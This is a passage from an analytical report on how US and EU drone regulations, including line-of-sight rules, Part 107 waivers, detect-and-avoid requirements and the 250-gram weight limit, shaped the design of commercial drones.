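# How drone rules in the United States and Europe shaped the design of autonomous commercial drones

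## Line of sight, detect-and-avoid and the ways a rule can affect a design

A drone is an aircraft with no pilot on board. Companies, farmers, police forces and researchers use drones to deliver parcels, survey land, spray crops and inspect power lines. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates civil flying in the United States. In 2025 it forecast that the country's commercial drone fleet would pass one million by the end of that year and reach 1.18 million by 2029 (Government Accountability Office, *Transforming Aviation*, 2026). In the European Union, the European Commission writes the drone rules, and the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, explains them to operators.

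An ordinary small drone must stay low (below 400 feet in the US, 120 metres in the EU) and within sight of the people responsible for it. Flights beyond their sight still need special permission. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reported on 3 December that a general US rule for such flights was still under White House review, four days before its legal deadline. Rules like these affect what engineers build as well as who may fly where, because there is little reason to add a sensor or software that doesn't help a drone get permission to fly.

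### Who else flies that low

American law keeps most crewed aircraft above the drones' 400-foot ceiling. Under *Minimum safe altitudes* in the eCFR, the online Code of Federal Regulations, a pilot must stay 1,000 feet above the highest nearby obstacle over a town and 500 feet above the ground elsewhere. On paper, the 500-foot minimum leaves a 100-foot gap between drones and crewed aircraft.

Exceptions to the 500-foot floor allow crewed aircraft to fly below it. Aircraft can go lower to take off and land. Over open water and sparsely populated land, the floor doesn't apply as long as the pilot keeps 500 feet from any person, vehicle, vessel or structure. Helicopters may fly lower anywhere if they endanger nobody on the ground, and powered parachutes may do the same outside towns. People GAO interviewed listed helicopters, small planes, gliders and crop dusters as frequent traffic below 500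 feet. Crop dusters seem to be the most affected by drones. In AVweb's *Drone Encounters With Ag Aircraft Increase In 2025 Season*, 20% of agricultural operators reported unsafe encounters with drones that year. Collisions are much rarer. US accident investigators had opened 37 drone cases since 2006, and by September 2025 they had attributed five of them to a mid-air collision between a drone and a crewed aircraft.

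Pilots at these heights mostly keep apart by looking out of the window. The eCFR's *Right-of-way rules* require everyone operating an aircraft, weather permitting, to stay vigilant "so as to see and avoid other aircraft". Under the same rules, balloons have priority over all other aircraft, and gliders have priority over powered aircraft. When two similar aircraft converge, the one on the other's right has priority. Two aircraft meeting head-on both turn right. An aircraft that must give way may not pass over, under or ahead of the other unless "well clear" of it. The regulation gives no distance for "well clear", so pilots judge it by eye.

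A drone doesn't fit this arrangement because it has nobody on board to look out for other aircraft and is too small for other pilots to spot reliably. The *UAS BVLOS ARC Final Report* (2022), by an advisory committee that the FAA set up in 2021, gathers evidence on the problem. In one experiment, by Ryan Wallace and Samuel Vance, pilots approaching to land saw a small drone in 12 of 40 cases. They saw moving drones in 9 of 18 cases and stationary ones in 3 of 22, and generally found the task much harder than they had expected. The FAA had acknowledged the problem in 2015, when it proposed its rule for small drones, and it responded by making drones give way to all other aircraft.

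The committee also argued that see-and-avoid works poorly between crewed aircraft. It took an estimate that pilots detect about 70% of the aircraft in their field of view, assumed that a typical cockpit shows about 25% of the surrounding sky, and multiplied the two to get 17.5%. That figure is probably too low, because the multiplication treats threats as equally likely from every direction, whereas an aeroplane moving forward meets much of its traffic ahead. The committee also had a reason to favour a low figure, since it wanted regulators to accept sensors in place of eyes. But its broader point, that collisions are rare largely because the sky is mostly empty, still holds. This makes "as safe as a human pilot" an ambiguous benchmark for drones. It could mean as safe as a pilot who always fulfils the legal duty to see and avoid, or as safe as pilots are in practice, which is much less safe.

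### Line of sight and what replaces it

The simplest substitute for a pilot's view from on board is a person watching from the ground. In flight within visual line of sight (VLOS), the pilot or a helper can see the drone with unaided eyes. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2019) requires the pilot to see well enough to steer the drone away from other aircraft, people and obstacles. American rules similarly require the operator to know the drone's position, height and direction, and to watch the surrounding airspace.

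Flying by line of sight means watching both the drone and the sky around it. A visual observer helps with either task and warns the pilot. EU law distinguishes an "unmanned aircraft observer", who stands beside the pilot and watches the drone, from an "airspace observer", who scans for hazards.

In flight beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS), nobody responsible for the drone can see it directly. Some operators have kept observers even on long routes, posting them along the ground or putting them in a chase plane. The FAA committee complained that this raised costs significantly and limited what drones could usefully do, which is plausible for a delivery service that needs a second aircraft to follow its drone.

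The alternative is detect-and-avoid (DAA), the sensors, software and procedures a drone uses to find other aircraft and keep away from them. Cooperative aircraft, which broadcast their position, are easier to find than non-cooperative aircraft, which do not. The usual broadcast is ADS-B (automatic dependent surveillance-broadcast). ADS-B Out equipment uses satellites to work out an aircraft's position and transmits its position, height and speed at least once a second. ADS-B In equipment, on the drone or on the ground, receives those transmissions. Electronic conspicuity is the general term for being detectable by such a broadcast.

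A drone needs only a radio receiver to detect cooperative aircraft, which broadcast their position. It needs a camera, microphones or radar to detect the many others. American rules require ADS-B Out mainly around large airports and at higher altitudes. Many gliders and balloons have no electrical system to run it, police and military crews may switch it off on sensitive missions, and some private owners dislike being tracked.

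### Automatic, autonomous and supervised flight

Detecting an aircraft and avoiding it are separate tasks, and a person can do either. GAO describes one delivery company whose operations-centre staff track nearby aircraft through ADS-B In and direct the drones away from them. Another company's drones detect aircraft by radio or sound and steer clear on their own.

EU terminology distinguishes automatic operation, in which the drone follows a program and a pilot can step in, from autonomous operation, in which, under the European Commission regulation, the drone flies "without the remote pilot being able to intervene". EASA's *What are the applicability dates under EU regulation 2019/947 and 2019/945?*, a page of questions and answers for drone users, describes an autonomous drone somewhat differently, as one that can fly safely without a pilot's intervention, using artificial intelligence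 to handle unforeseen emergencies.

The legal definition depends on whether the pilot can intervene, while EASA's description depends on whether the drone needs the pilot to. A drone that handles every emergency by itself while a pilot has a working override is therefore automatic under the legal definition but autonomous under EASA's description. Because the legal definition governs, an engineer cannot change the drone's category by making its software more capable, but can change it by removing the override.

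The level of human supervision depends on what a person can observe and do, not on how skilled the software is. A person may steer by hand, or may monitor a programmed flight and be able to take over. The FAA's instructions to its advisory committee included a case with very little supervision, in which a person defines and starts the mission but "has no access to flight controls".

### Kinds of rule, and four routes into a design

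A permissive rule allows flights that the law had banned or approved only case by case, while a restrictive rule prohibits something. Part 107, the FAA's 2016 rule for small drones, was permissive because it routinely allowed a class of flights that had previously needed waivers and exemptions (individual permissions to depart from a rule). The American ban on small drones transmitting ADS-B Out without special authorisation is restrictive.

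Rules also differ in how they state a requirement. Prescriptive rules name the means of meeting it. The line-of-sight rule, for example, requires the pilot to watch the drone with unaided eyes, and a better view through a camera does not count. Performance-based rules set a result and leave the means open. The European Commission regulation, for instance, requires the operator of a riskier flight to propose a safety level equivalent to that of crewed aviation, along with measures for reaching it. This distinction is independent of the earlier one. Part 107 was both permissive and prescriptive, since it allowed drone flights on condition that somebody kept watching the aircraft.

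The US Department of Transportation describes the FAA's August 2025 proposal for flight beyond line of sight as performance-based, and FLYING's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal* describes it similarly, but the proposal also contains fixed limits of 400 feet and 87 knots. At FAA listening sessions in January 2026, some in the industry favored performance-based rules and argued that prescriptive requirements would hold back a fast-moving industry, according to the FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026). Leaving the method open, however, makes it more work to prove that a design complies. FAA officials told GAO that they must assess every waiver application individually because no standards yet exist for the avoidance systems that operators propose.

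Rules of all these kinds reach a design by four routes.

**Forbidding or requiring a function.** EASA does not allow autonomous drones in the EU's "open" category, which covers low-risk flights without prior authorisation. EASA's reason is that the category has no system for verifying them thoroughly enough. A manufacturer selling into that market must therefore leave the pilot a way to take over, however good the software is. The ADS-B Out ban is equally direct. The FAA fears that transmissions from very large numbers of drones would saturate the frequencies that crewed aircraft depend on. A small drone can therefore receive other aircraft's positions but cannot broadcast its own by the same means, so the drone or its operator must do the avoiding.

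**Setting a threshold.** The European open category stops at 25 kg, and a heavier drone needs either an authorisation or a certificate. The American small-drone rule stops at 55 pounds (about 25 kg), including whatever the drone carries. A designer whose drone is close to the limit has a reason to leave out a second battery or an extra sensor, even if it would make the aircraft safer.

Rules can also affect a drone's design by determining what evidence an operator needs to get permission to fly. An EU operator who wants to go outside the open category's limits must submit a risk assessment that weighs factors listed in the regulation, including the density of people below, the drone's dimensions, the class of airspace, and whether anyone can see the drone. Features that lower a listed risk help the application, while other improvements may not. In the US, an applicant for a waiver to fly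 beyond line of sight must explain how the drone will detect and avoid other aircraft. By December 2025 the FAA had approved over 1,000 of these waivers, most of them relying on ADS-B In. A new applicant could reasonably conclude that ADS-B In would require the least new evidence.

Small drones must currently give way to all other aircraft, so in principle a drone flying beyond line of sight has to detect even those that do not broadcast their position. The FAA proposal would shift part of that burden by giving drones presumptive right of way over crewed aircraft that do not broadcast, except in the controlled airspace around busier airports, over the most densely populated areas, and where the crewed aircraft is taking off or landing. Over much of the country, a receiver might then be enough to meet the legal duty, which would make a camera optional, although the right-of-way clause does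 not mention cameras. More than half of the roughly 3,100 public comments discussed this change. The US Hang Gliding & Paragliding Association had already objected in 2022 that its pilots cannot give way to something they can hardly see.

### Telling a rule's effect from other causes

A design can fit a rule without the rule having caused it. Cost, battery weight and the reliability of available sensors would have shaped drones under any rules, and every gram of sensor reduces range or payload. Crediting a rule with a design choice requires some reason to think engineers would have chosen differently without it.

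A statement from the designer or the regulator can supply that reason. So can a product change soon after a new rule, or a company building or flying differently under different countries' laws. None of this is proof. Manufacturers who want looser rules have a motive to blame the present ones, and regulators have a motive to describe their rules as effective. A product may change in the year of a new rule because a sensor became cheap that year. Countries also differ in terrain and air traffic. A claim is stronger when two of these kinds of evidence agree and cost, weight and sensor maturity do not explain the choice equally well.

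ADS-B In dominates among American waivers, but that count alone cannot establish that companies chose it because of what the FAA accepts. Drone companies told GAO that it is the most effective method for finding aircraft that broadcast their position, with a range of a few miles in one company's case. Among the alternatives, cameras confuse aircraft with birds, microphones pick up wind and motorway noise, and ground radar can have a short range and ties the operator to one area. Extra sensors also add weight, which makes a collision worse. Some commenters on the 2025 proposal called the equipment for finding non-cooperative aircraft prohibitively expensive. The FAA had approved at least one operator for each of the alternatives, so it was not shutting them out, though waivers may well have reinforced the choice of ADS-B In.

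The absence of ADS-B Out from small drones is a much better example of a rule affecting a design. The regulation forbids them to transmit it, and the regulator, in explaining why, assumed that large numbers of drones would otherwise carry the transmitters. Cost would have kept some operators from fitting one anyway, but it cannot explain why nearly all drones lack them.

Sometimes a rule is in place but no one builds the design it allows. The FAA wrote a performance standard for a position beacon, the Traffic Awareness Beacon System, that gliders, balloons and other aircraft exempt from ADS-B Out could carry voluntarily. The advisory committee based its 2022 right-of-way recommendations partly on it. When GAO reported in February 2026, no manufacturer had produced the beacon, partly because of the development cost.

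## The US line-of-sight rule and its waivers, 2012 to 2026

In 2012 an American company had no ordinary legal way to fly a drone for business. Aviation rules were written for aircraft with a certified design and a pilot on board, and a small drone photographing a building site had neither. Congress addressed this in section 333 of the FAA Modernization and Reform Act of 2012. According to a notice in the Federal Register (2026), the section required the Secretary of Transportation to determine which drones could fly safely and whether they needed a waiver, an authorization or an airworthiness certificate. The FAA issued the first approval in 2014.

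Each approval was an exemption for one company. The first went to film and television producers, who had to use licensed pilots, keep the drone in sight, fly only by day and stay inside a closed set. Exemptions for other businesses soon came to require a pilot and a separate visual observer, a 400-foot ceiling, and a distance of at least 500 feet from people not involved in the flight. The usual conditions did not require equipment to detect other aircraft. Two people with an off-the-shelf camera drone could meet them, so a company gained no legal advantage by fitting sensors.

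### What Part 107 requires

Part 107 took effect on 29 August 2016 and replaced most of these exemptions with one general rule. It sets the 55-pound weight limit and the 400-foot ceiling, but a drone close to a structure may fly up to 400 feet above the structure's top. This lets a drone inspect a tall mast without special permission.

Section 107.31, the line-of-sight rule, requires that the pilot, and the observer if there is one, be able to see the drone throughout the flight with no visual aid except glasses or contact lenses. One of them must actually be watching it. Part 107 made the observer optional, so routine flights needed one person fewer than under section 333. But a company could not use observers to extend the range, because the pilot also had to be able to see the drone. Section 107.35 allows each pilot only one drone at a time, and section 107.37 requires drones to give way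 to other aircraft.

By a rough calculation, the line-of-sight rule keeps a small drone within a few hundred metres of its pilot. A person with normal eyesight can make out detail down to about one arcminute, a sixtieth of a degree. A drone 35 cm across fills that angle at about 1.2 km, where it is little more than a dot. The pilot also has to tell which way the drone is heading, which means seeing parts of it, so it has to stay much closer. Long endurance is still useful within that distance, for example to survey a field without changing batteries, but long range and a radio link that works at 20 km are not.

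The FAA considered letting avoidance technology replace the pilot's eyesight but decided against it, arguing in 2016 that the technology was not mature enough and that a camera on the drone gives the pilot too narrow a view of the sky. It made section 107.31 waivable so that operators could present evidence as the equipment improved. GAO's *FAA Should Improve Its Approach to Integrating Drones* (2023) reports that FAA officials were still citing the lack of industry standards for avoidance technology. Without standards, the FAA approved few flights that relied on sensors, which in turn left little operating data from which to write those standards.

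### What a waiver applicant has to prove

The FAA's page *What is a Waiver?* lists the provisions the agency can waive, including line of sight, the observer rules, the limit of one drone per pilot, the duty to give way, and the limits on speed, height and weather. The 55-pound limit is not on the list, so a heavier drone needs an exemption. A company that flies other people's goods beyond line of sight for payment needs an air carrier certificate.

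*Sample Part 107.31*, from the drone-training company Pilot Institute, is a model waiver application for a flight along Highway 59 in Washington County, Utah, to inspect a power line that runs for miles beyond the pilot. The applicant first chooses which provisions to ask the FAA to waive, and the FAA advises requesting only what the mission needs. The applicant then describes the operation in full, including its location, its limits and the crew's procedures. To meet the legal test given in the FAA's application instructions, the application must combine a complete description with a justification that "establishes that the operation can safely be conducted".

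The hard part of a waiver application is the justification, in which the applicant lists the hazards and a measure to reduce each one. For section 107.31, the applicant has to explain what will replace the pilot's eyes. The FAA's *ASHub Waiver Instructions* give onboard detect-and-avoid systems and radar tracking as examples. The FAA's *Part 107 Waivers* page adds that the agency's main concern is whether the flight stays safe in unusual circumstances, and it asks how staff will keep their skills up. According to the FAA's *Part 107 Waiver Section Specific Evaluation Information*, evaluators consider the evidence that each measure makes the hazard less likely or less severe, and the risk the applicant expects to remain. Manuals help the application, although the FAA does not formally approve them.

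For the power line, the company would have to explain what happens when a crop duster with no transmitter crosses the line, since the drone's ADS-B In receiver would not detect it. If the company answers that the drone will stay lower than crewed aircraft, it needs some reason to believe that those aircraft stay higher there.

The company submits all this online. The FAA aims to decide within 90 days, but it may send questions first. It cancels the application if the company doesn't answer by the deadline.

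The FAA does not tell waiver applicants what level of risk is low enough. It publishes guiding questions for each provision and has listed sample safety measures, but it warned that including them "will not guarantee a finding that the operation can be safely conducted" (FAA, 2023). This is an extreme form of performance-based rule because it requires safety but sets no numerical threshold for it.

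### Refusals

The FAA rejected most early waiver requests. General Aviation News' *FAA issues Part 107 waivers, airspace authorizations* (2016) reported that the agency issued 36 waivers and rejected 71 requests in the first eight weeks. A 2018 audit by the Transportation Department's Inspector General, *Opportunities Exist for FAA To Strengthen Its Review and Oversight Processes*, found that the FAA had disapproved 73% of operational requests, the category that includes flights over people and beyond line of sight. The auditors found that the FAA struggled to get enough information from applicants and to explain its refusals. They also worried that slow or unexplained decisions would tempt operators to fly without permission.

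GAO's figures for fiscal years 2019 to 2021 are similar. Of 17,098 requests, the FAA approved 3,492 and denied 10,712. Applicants withdrew or the FAA cancelled most of the rest. The FAA denied 75% of the requests it decided.

The FAA told GAO that most denials were for incomplete applications. That is probably accurate, but the FAA shares the blame, since an applicant who doesn't know what it will accept can't easily tell when an application is complete. GAO found that the guidance called for procedures to avoid collisions but gave no example of one the FAA would approve. Nine of the 15 industry representatives GAO interviewed said the requirements were unclear. One described a process of trial and error and said the uncertainty made it hard to justify further funding. Ten of the 15 had received conflicting answers from different FAA offices. In one case the FAA approved a large drone, then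 withdrew the approval and told the company to reapply, and a day later told it not to reapply because another office would refuse.

FAA officials replied that a waiver is by nature an exception to a regulation, so the law limits how far they can standardise one. They also said the applicant must prove safety. The legal point is fair, but in 2025 the FAA offered something very close to a standard waiver.

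The overall refusal rate also understates how hard it was to get permission to fly beyond line of sight. Pilot Institute's *Part 107 Waivers* (2024) reports that the FAA had granted about 3,600 waivers by January 2020, more than 95% of them for flying at night. Its sample application for power-line flights, which were due to start in November 2020, lists only 57 line-of-sight waivers since 2016.

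### How many waivers there are

The number has risen a great deal since then, but published counts differ. The trade association AUVSI counted 203 waivers for flight beyond line of sight in 2024 alone (*FAA Data Confirms What the Drone Industry Already Knows*, Inside Unmanned Systems). The Inspector General's June 2025 audit found 190 by October 2024, held by 134 operators, as reported in McNabb (2025), *FAA Makes Significant BVLOS Progress, But Critical Gaps Remain*. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, obtained a separate series for police and fire departments through a freedom-of-information request.

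| Count | Date or period | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | 2016 to about 2020 | Waivers of section 107.31 | Pilot Institute |
| 284 | May 2024 | Unexpired waivers of section 107.31 | Pilot Institute |
| 190 | By October 2024 | Waivers for flight beyond line of sight | McNabb |
| 203 | During 2024 | Part 107 waivers for flight beyond line of sight | Inside Unmanned Systems |
| 976 | 2018 to April 2025 | Police, fire and other first-responder waivers | EFF |
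| Over 1,000 | April 2025 to February 2026 | Agencies with the new public safety waiver | EFF |
| Over 1,000 | By December 2025 | Waivers held by companies, public safety bodies and individuals | GAO |
| 1,600 | November 2026 | Entries on the FAA's list of public safety waivers | FAA |

The rise from 190 to over 1,000 does not mean that the total grew fivefold in fourteen months, because the first count is incomplete and the second probably is too. Pilot Institute had counted 284 unexpired waivers five months before the count of 190, so the 190 cannot be every waiver the FAA had ever granted. The auditors may have used a narrower definition, for instance by leaving out flights that an observer can still see. The two public safety series add up to nearly 2,000 by February 2026, so GAO most likely counted only one legal route, presumably Part 107, which companies and many fire and police departments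 use.

AUVSI reported that the FAA granted 809 Part 107 waivers of all kinds in 2024, up 256% from the year before, which implies about 227 in 2023. That is consistent with Pilot Institute's count of 207 recipients for 2023, so the growth is real, though it came late in the period. McNabb also gives a much larger figure from the audit, a rise in approvals from 1,229 in 2020 to 26,870 in 2023, but this must count approved operations rather than waivers.

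### Observers in the FAA's test programmes

The FAA also ran test programmes with state, local and tribal governments. The Integration Pilot Program began with ten of them in May 2018. One withdrew, and the other nine and their industry partners made more than 21,000 flights before the programme ended in October 2020. Eight of the nine immediately joined its successor, BEYOND, which aimed to allow routine flights beyond line of sight under rules instead of individual permissions.

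By the time of the June 2025 audit, BEYOND participants had made more than 44,000 flights beyond the pilot's line of sight. Fewer than 763, about 2%, had no visual observer watching the drone from along the route. Two participants made 95% of the flights. The programme set each participant a goal of eight flights without an observer in one month, with the target rising after that. Three of the eight participants partly met this goal, and one made flights without observers at a commercially useful scale. The auditors found no flights without an observer among the 85,753 made in the FAA's other partnership programmes.

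The figure of 763 is less reliable than it looks. Unmanned Airspace's *Inspector General says FAA could improve BVLOS programme goals and data* reported that FAA records showed one operator using observers on its flights, while the operator told the auditors it used none. Because a few participants made nearly all the flights, a mistake about one large operator could change the total many times over. The auditors also found operators filed under the wrong programme. It would be safer to say that most flights had observers than to give a figure of 98%.

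Engineering preference is unlikely to explain the use of observers, since participants complained that observers made the flights uneconomic. They blamed regulation, but all eight also cited technical problems and the lack of a drone traffic management system, so some of them might have kept observers for a while under looser rules.

BEYOND's second phase runs until 2029. *How New FAA Program Plans to Tackle Increased Drone Integration* (Daleo, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the FAA announced it would choose eight new government participants and study flights at airports, in controlled airspace and across borders. The FAA also plans to change the performance goals, which four of the first eight participants had called a poor fit for their operations.

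### How well observers work

The BEYOND figures record whether an observer was present. They do not measure how many aircraft the observers spotted, or how early.

According to FAA guidance on collision avoidance, a pilot needs about 12.5 seconds from first seeing another aircraft to starting to move out of its way. Most of that time is spent recognising the collision course and deciding what to do. A small aeroplane at 100 knots covers about 640 metres in 12.5 seconds. A ground observer also has to warn the drone's pilot, so the observer has to see the aeroplane from further away than that. Eyesight allows this in principle, since an aeroplane with a body 1.2 metres wide, flying straight at the observer, spans one arcminute at about 4 km, which is 80 seconds away. In practice, the observer has to be looking at the right patch of sky, may have to pick out the aeroplane against haze or trees,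 and may have been watching for hours with nothing happening.

Wallace and Vance tested how well pilots could see a drone while approaching to land, whereas observers on the ground look for aircraft. Their result is poor evidence about ground observers because a drone is a much smaller target than an aeroplane and a pilot on approach is busy. Ground observers can also hear an engine before they see anything. An avionics manufacturer told GAO that cameras can find hard-to-see aircraft better than an observer can, but manufacturers have an interest in saying so.

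For about a decade, the FAA asked applicants to show with data that their sensors worked, but accepted people by default without asking for similar data about each one. That was arguably reasonable, because people have watched the sky for aircraft for a century and their failures are familiar. But it gave applicants a strong reason to hire an observer and leave the sensor for later.

### Shielded flights and docks

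Operators could also fly where there were few other aircraft to avoid. The FAA's *Part 91 Public Aircraft/Public Safety Operations Certificate of Waiver and Authorization* (2025), a Q&A for police and fire departments, defines shielded flight. Outside controlled airspace, the drone stays at or below 200 feet or, if it is within 100 feet of an obstruction, no more than 100 feet above that obstruction, and never above 400 feet.

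Shielded flight close to structures works because most crewed aircraft must stay higher and pilots avoid buildings and wires for their own safety, though helicopters and crop dusters can legally fly there. It suits power-line inspection, since the drone has to be near the wires to photograph them. Engineers would have chosen that flight path without the rule, but the rule did affect the equipment. A shielded drone needs accurate navigation and a way to avoid hitting the structure, and it has much less need for a radar or camera that can detect aircraft a mile away.

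A dock, a weatherproof box that houses, charges and launches a drone, reduces on-site staffing further because the pilot can work from an office in another town. It saves little money if an observer still has to drive to the site, so its commercial value depends on permission to fly without one. That permission has recently become easier to get. Drone News Africa (2026) reported a waiver for the American company ResilienX that covers both a pilot in the field and remote supervision of drones in docks, with the same safety measures for each. Part of ResilienX's safety case relies on a data service from an outside supplier, NUAIR. The FAA had already accepted the service, so operators that use it do not have to prove it from scratch.

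Labour costs would have made docks attractive under any rules. The rules mainly affected when companies could use them as intended.

### Police drones under the 2025 waiver

A police force sending a drone to an emergency call needs to fly it across a city without posting observers along the way. Government agencies can do this under Part 91, the general flying rules, instead of Part 107. A drone pilot can't see and avoid other aircraft as section 91.113 requires, so the agency needs a waiver of that section.

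The drone maker Skydio traces the current version to an approval the New York City Police Department received in September 2024. It allowed flights across 85% of the city, relying only on low altitude and ADS-B to avoid other aircraft. Skydio says the next approval, for Oklahoma City, became the FAA's model. According to Skydio's *FAA Part 91 BVLOS Waiver Overhaul*, earlier approvals had depended on a particular type of airspace, while Oklahoma City's could apply to any built-up area if the drone stayed below 200 feet.

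In New York's airspace, nearly all aircraft must broadcast their position, so an ADS-B In receiver detects almost all of them. Elsewhere, the safety argument depends much more on crewed aircraft not flying as low as drones.

In April 2025 the FAA turned this into a standard waiver package with checklists, which agencies request by email. DroneXL (2026), a trade news site, reported that several of the first applications were approved in two to three days, where custom safety cases had taken months. According to an EFF article, the FAA granted 410 approvals in the first two months. The waiver lasts 48 months, sets no maximum distance and makes observers optional. The drone must carry an anti-collision light visible for three miles at night and keep a light on by day. Skydio's training slides say the ADS-B receiver must pick up both frequencies that aircraft use.

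Agencies can choose between two versions of the waiver. One limits them to shielded flight with ADS-B In. The other allows flight up to 400 feet but requires a system that meets industry standards and also detects aircraft that do not broadcast, using radar, sound or cameras. By July 2025, about 87% of applicants fit the shielded version and 13% had the more advanced equipment.

This is one of the clearest examples in the American record of engineering choices under a rule, because the FAA offered both versions at the same time. It allowed 200 extra feet for better sensors, but most agencies took the lower ceiling with no extra sensor, apparently because police forces didn't think the added height was worth the money. Cost therefore explains much of the choice, but only because the rule accepts the cheaper design as safe enough. Some forces did choose better sensors. EFF cites the police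 in Campbell, California, which in October 2024 announced a system combining radar with cameras so that one pilot could fly by day and night.

The standard waiver also covers only one drone per pilot. Agencies that want one pilot to fly several at once still go through individual review, and only 14 agencies had this permission by March 2026.

The FAA's *Part 107 Waivers Issued* shows the same standardisation outside Part 91. In one run of 25 consecutive entries, 11 waive the same three provisions, which cover line of sight, flight over people and flight over moving vehicles. Police, fire or emergency services hold nearly all of the 11. Volunteer fire departments usually don't qualify for the Part 91 waiver, but the FAA offers them a nearly equivalent one under Part 107.

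### Did waivers teach the FAA, or hold designs back?

The best argument for waivers is the history of night flying, which Part 107 originally banned. The FAA was unsure of the risk, so it first tried night flying in small cases through thousands of waivers, each of which it could revoke. In January 2021 it published a rule that allowed anyone with the right training and an anti-collision light to fly at night, and that May it cancelled the waivers. The move from New York to Oklahoma City to a national package looks like a faster version of the same process. An FAA official quoted in Autonomy Global's *FAA Sharpens Drone Rules for First Responders* described the aim as replacing ad hoc relief with "clear, scalable regulatory pathways".

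A regulator can learn from waivers only if it monitors how they are used, and the FAA often didn't. The 2018 audit found that the FAA had inspected few waiver holders. GAO reported in 2023 that the FAA had no formal process for collecting lessons from its pilot programmes or its reviews of waiver applications. The 2025 audit found that flight data was scattered across offices, prone to error and of limited use in writing rules. The newest waivers may make this worse, because holders must report incidents but don't have to report their flights regularly. More than a thousand agencies could therefore fly for four years without giving the FAA the flight counts it would need to calculate an incident rate.

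Michael Robbins, the president of AUVSI, says the system has been "actively suppressing innovation". AUVSI represents companies that want a looser rule, and its claim of billions in lost growth is hard to check. There is better evidence for the narrower claim that waivers delayed designs that were already feasible. The 2024 and 2025 police approvals relied on drones flying low and receiving ADS-B broadcasts from other aircraft. ADS-B receivers were not new, and most aircraft in busy airspace had been required to broadcast since January 2020. The main change between BEYOND's flights with observers and New York's flights without them was in the evidence the FAA would accept. Some of that change may have come from data gathered in the meantime, in which case the delay had some benefit.

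The FAA approved every major type of sensor, so the waiver process did not completely freeze drone design. A company with an unusual design could get permission if it had the time and money to build its own safety case, but a company that copied an approved design paid much less. Since 2025 the gap has widened for police and fire departments, because approval takes days for the standard package and anything outside it still needs individual review. This favours light drones that fly low and carry only a receiver. It also gives companies less reason to develop equipment that detects gliders, crop dusters and helicopters that don't broadcast their position.

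Companies whose missions no package covers still apply for waivers individually. AIN's *FAA Grants First High-seas BVLOS Waiver to Skyways* (November 2026) reported the first approval for a drone to fly out of sight over the high seas, inspecting a pipeline on its way to a Shell offshore platform. The FAA intends to phase out such waivers once its general rule for flight beyond line of sight takes effect.

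## Weight, impact-energy and product limits, 2015 to 2025

Besides granting waivers for particular flights, American and European regulators wrote rules about the drone itself, mostly to limit the harm if one falls on somebody. The best-known limit, 250 grams, began as the weight above which a drone had to be registered.

### Where 250 grams came from

In October 2015 the US government announced that hobbyists would have to register their drones, as commercial operators already did. The FAA asked a task force which drones were light enough to exempt. The group met for three days, and its 25 members included Amazon, Walmart, an airline pilots' union, the police chiefs' association and DJI, the Chinese company that is the largest maker of civilian drones.

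The UAS Registration Task Force's *Task Force Recommendations Final Report* (2015) derives a weight from the risk of a fatal injury. Earlier research, originally done for the British defence ministry, had found that an object carrying 80 joules of kinetic energy has a 30% chance of killing a person it hits on the head. The task force therefore needed to find the weight at which a falling drone reaches 80 joules.

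A falling drone speeds up until air drag equals its weight, and then falls at a steady terminal speed. Drag is ½ρSCV², where ρ is the density of air, S the area the drone presents to the air, C its drag coefficient and V its speed. Setting drag equal to the weight, mg, gives the terminal speed, and the kinetic energy follows:

V² = 2mg / (ρSC)

E = ½mV² = m²g / (ρSC)

The task force assumed air at sea level (1.225 kg per cubic metre), a drone measuring 10 by 20 cm (0.02 square metres) and a drag coefficient of 0.3. With those values, 80 joules corresponds to a mass of 245 grams and a speed of 25.6 metres per second. The task force rounded these to 250 grams and 25 metres per second, or about 57 mph.

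The drag coefficient looks too low. A smooth ball's is about 0.47, and a quadcopter's is probably higher because its arms and stopped propellers stick out. If the coefficient were 1 and nothing else changed, the answer would be about 450 grams.

The task force then estimated how often such a drone would kill someone. It assumed a crash every 100 flight hours over a city with 10,000 people per square mile, a fifth of them outdoors and exposed. That gave less than one death per 20 million flight hours, compared with roughly one per 20,000 for private flying. The estimate is partly pessimistic, because the law didn't allow drones over uninvolved people at all. However, the formula ignores the size of people's bodies. It counts only the drone's own 0.02 square metres as the area in which it could hit someone, which makes a hit look several times less likely than it is.

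Some members thought 250 grams was so low that it would cover toys and discredit the register, while others wanted no exemption at all. Some pointed to 25 years of bird-strike records, in which birds averaging four pounds had very rarely caused a fatal crash. The members settled on 250 grams for registration only, and agreed that the FAA should not use the same number for operating limits unless safety required it.

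The EU still adopted the 250-gram limit for its lightest class of drone in 2019, and the FAA adopted it for flights over people in 2021. *Defining a Lowest Risk UAS Category* (2017) criticizes the task force's method and says other countries copied the figure without examining the assumptions behind it. It puts the right limit about ten times higher, and argues that pilot skill and the number of people below matter far more than the drone's physical characteristics. The task force's formula supports this, since crowding and crash rates multiply the result directly. But a drone's weight is much easier for an inspector to check than a pilot's skill.

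### Drones of 249 and 199 grams

In October 2019 DJI launched the Mavic Mini, a folding camera drone, and advertised its weight of 249 grams as a selling point. That weight is strong evidence of the rule's effect, and the Japanese version of the drone is better evidence. Japanese law then applied to drones of 200 grams or more, and DJI sold a 199-gram version there with a smaller battery, which cut the maximum flight time from 30 minutes to 18. Cost and sensor technology can't explain why DJI sold the same drone 50 grams lighter in one country.

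In June 2022 Japan lowered its registration limit to 100 grams. A battery, a stabilised camera and four motors good enough for Japanese buyers would not fit into 99 grams, so DJI did not make a lighter Mini to meet the new limit. The 199-gram version no longer avoided registration either, so DJI sold its heavier standard models in Japan, which weighed 249 grams and had to be registered.

The lighter designs do less harm when they fall. If the frame stays the same, energy at terminal speed varies with the square of the mass, so a 199-gram Mini lands with about 36% less energy than a 249-gram one. But weight limits can also lead designers to leave out safety equipment. DJI's earlier Spark weighed 300 grams and had a forward obstacle sensor, while the first Mavic Mini, at 249 grams, could sense only what was beneath it. The Mini was also meant to be cheap, so the weight limit may not be the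 only reason it lacked a forward sensor. By 2022 DJI had fitted forward, backward and downward sensors to a drone of the same weight.

This mattered mainly to hobbyists, because an American company flying under Part 107 has to register its drone whatever it weighs. The weight limit became directly useful to businesses only when the FAA attached a different privilege to it.

### Flying over people

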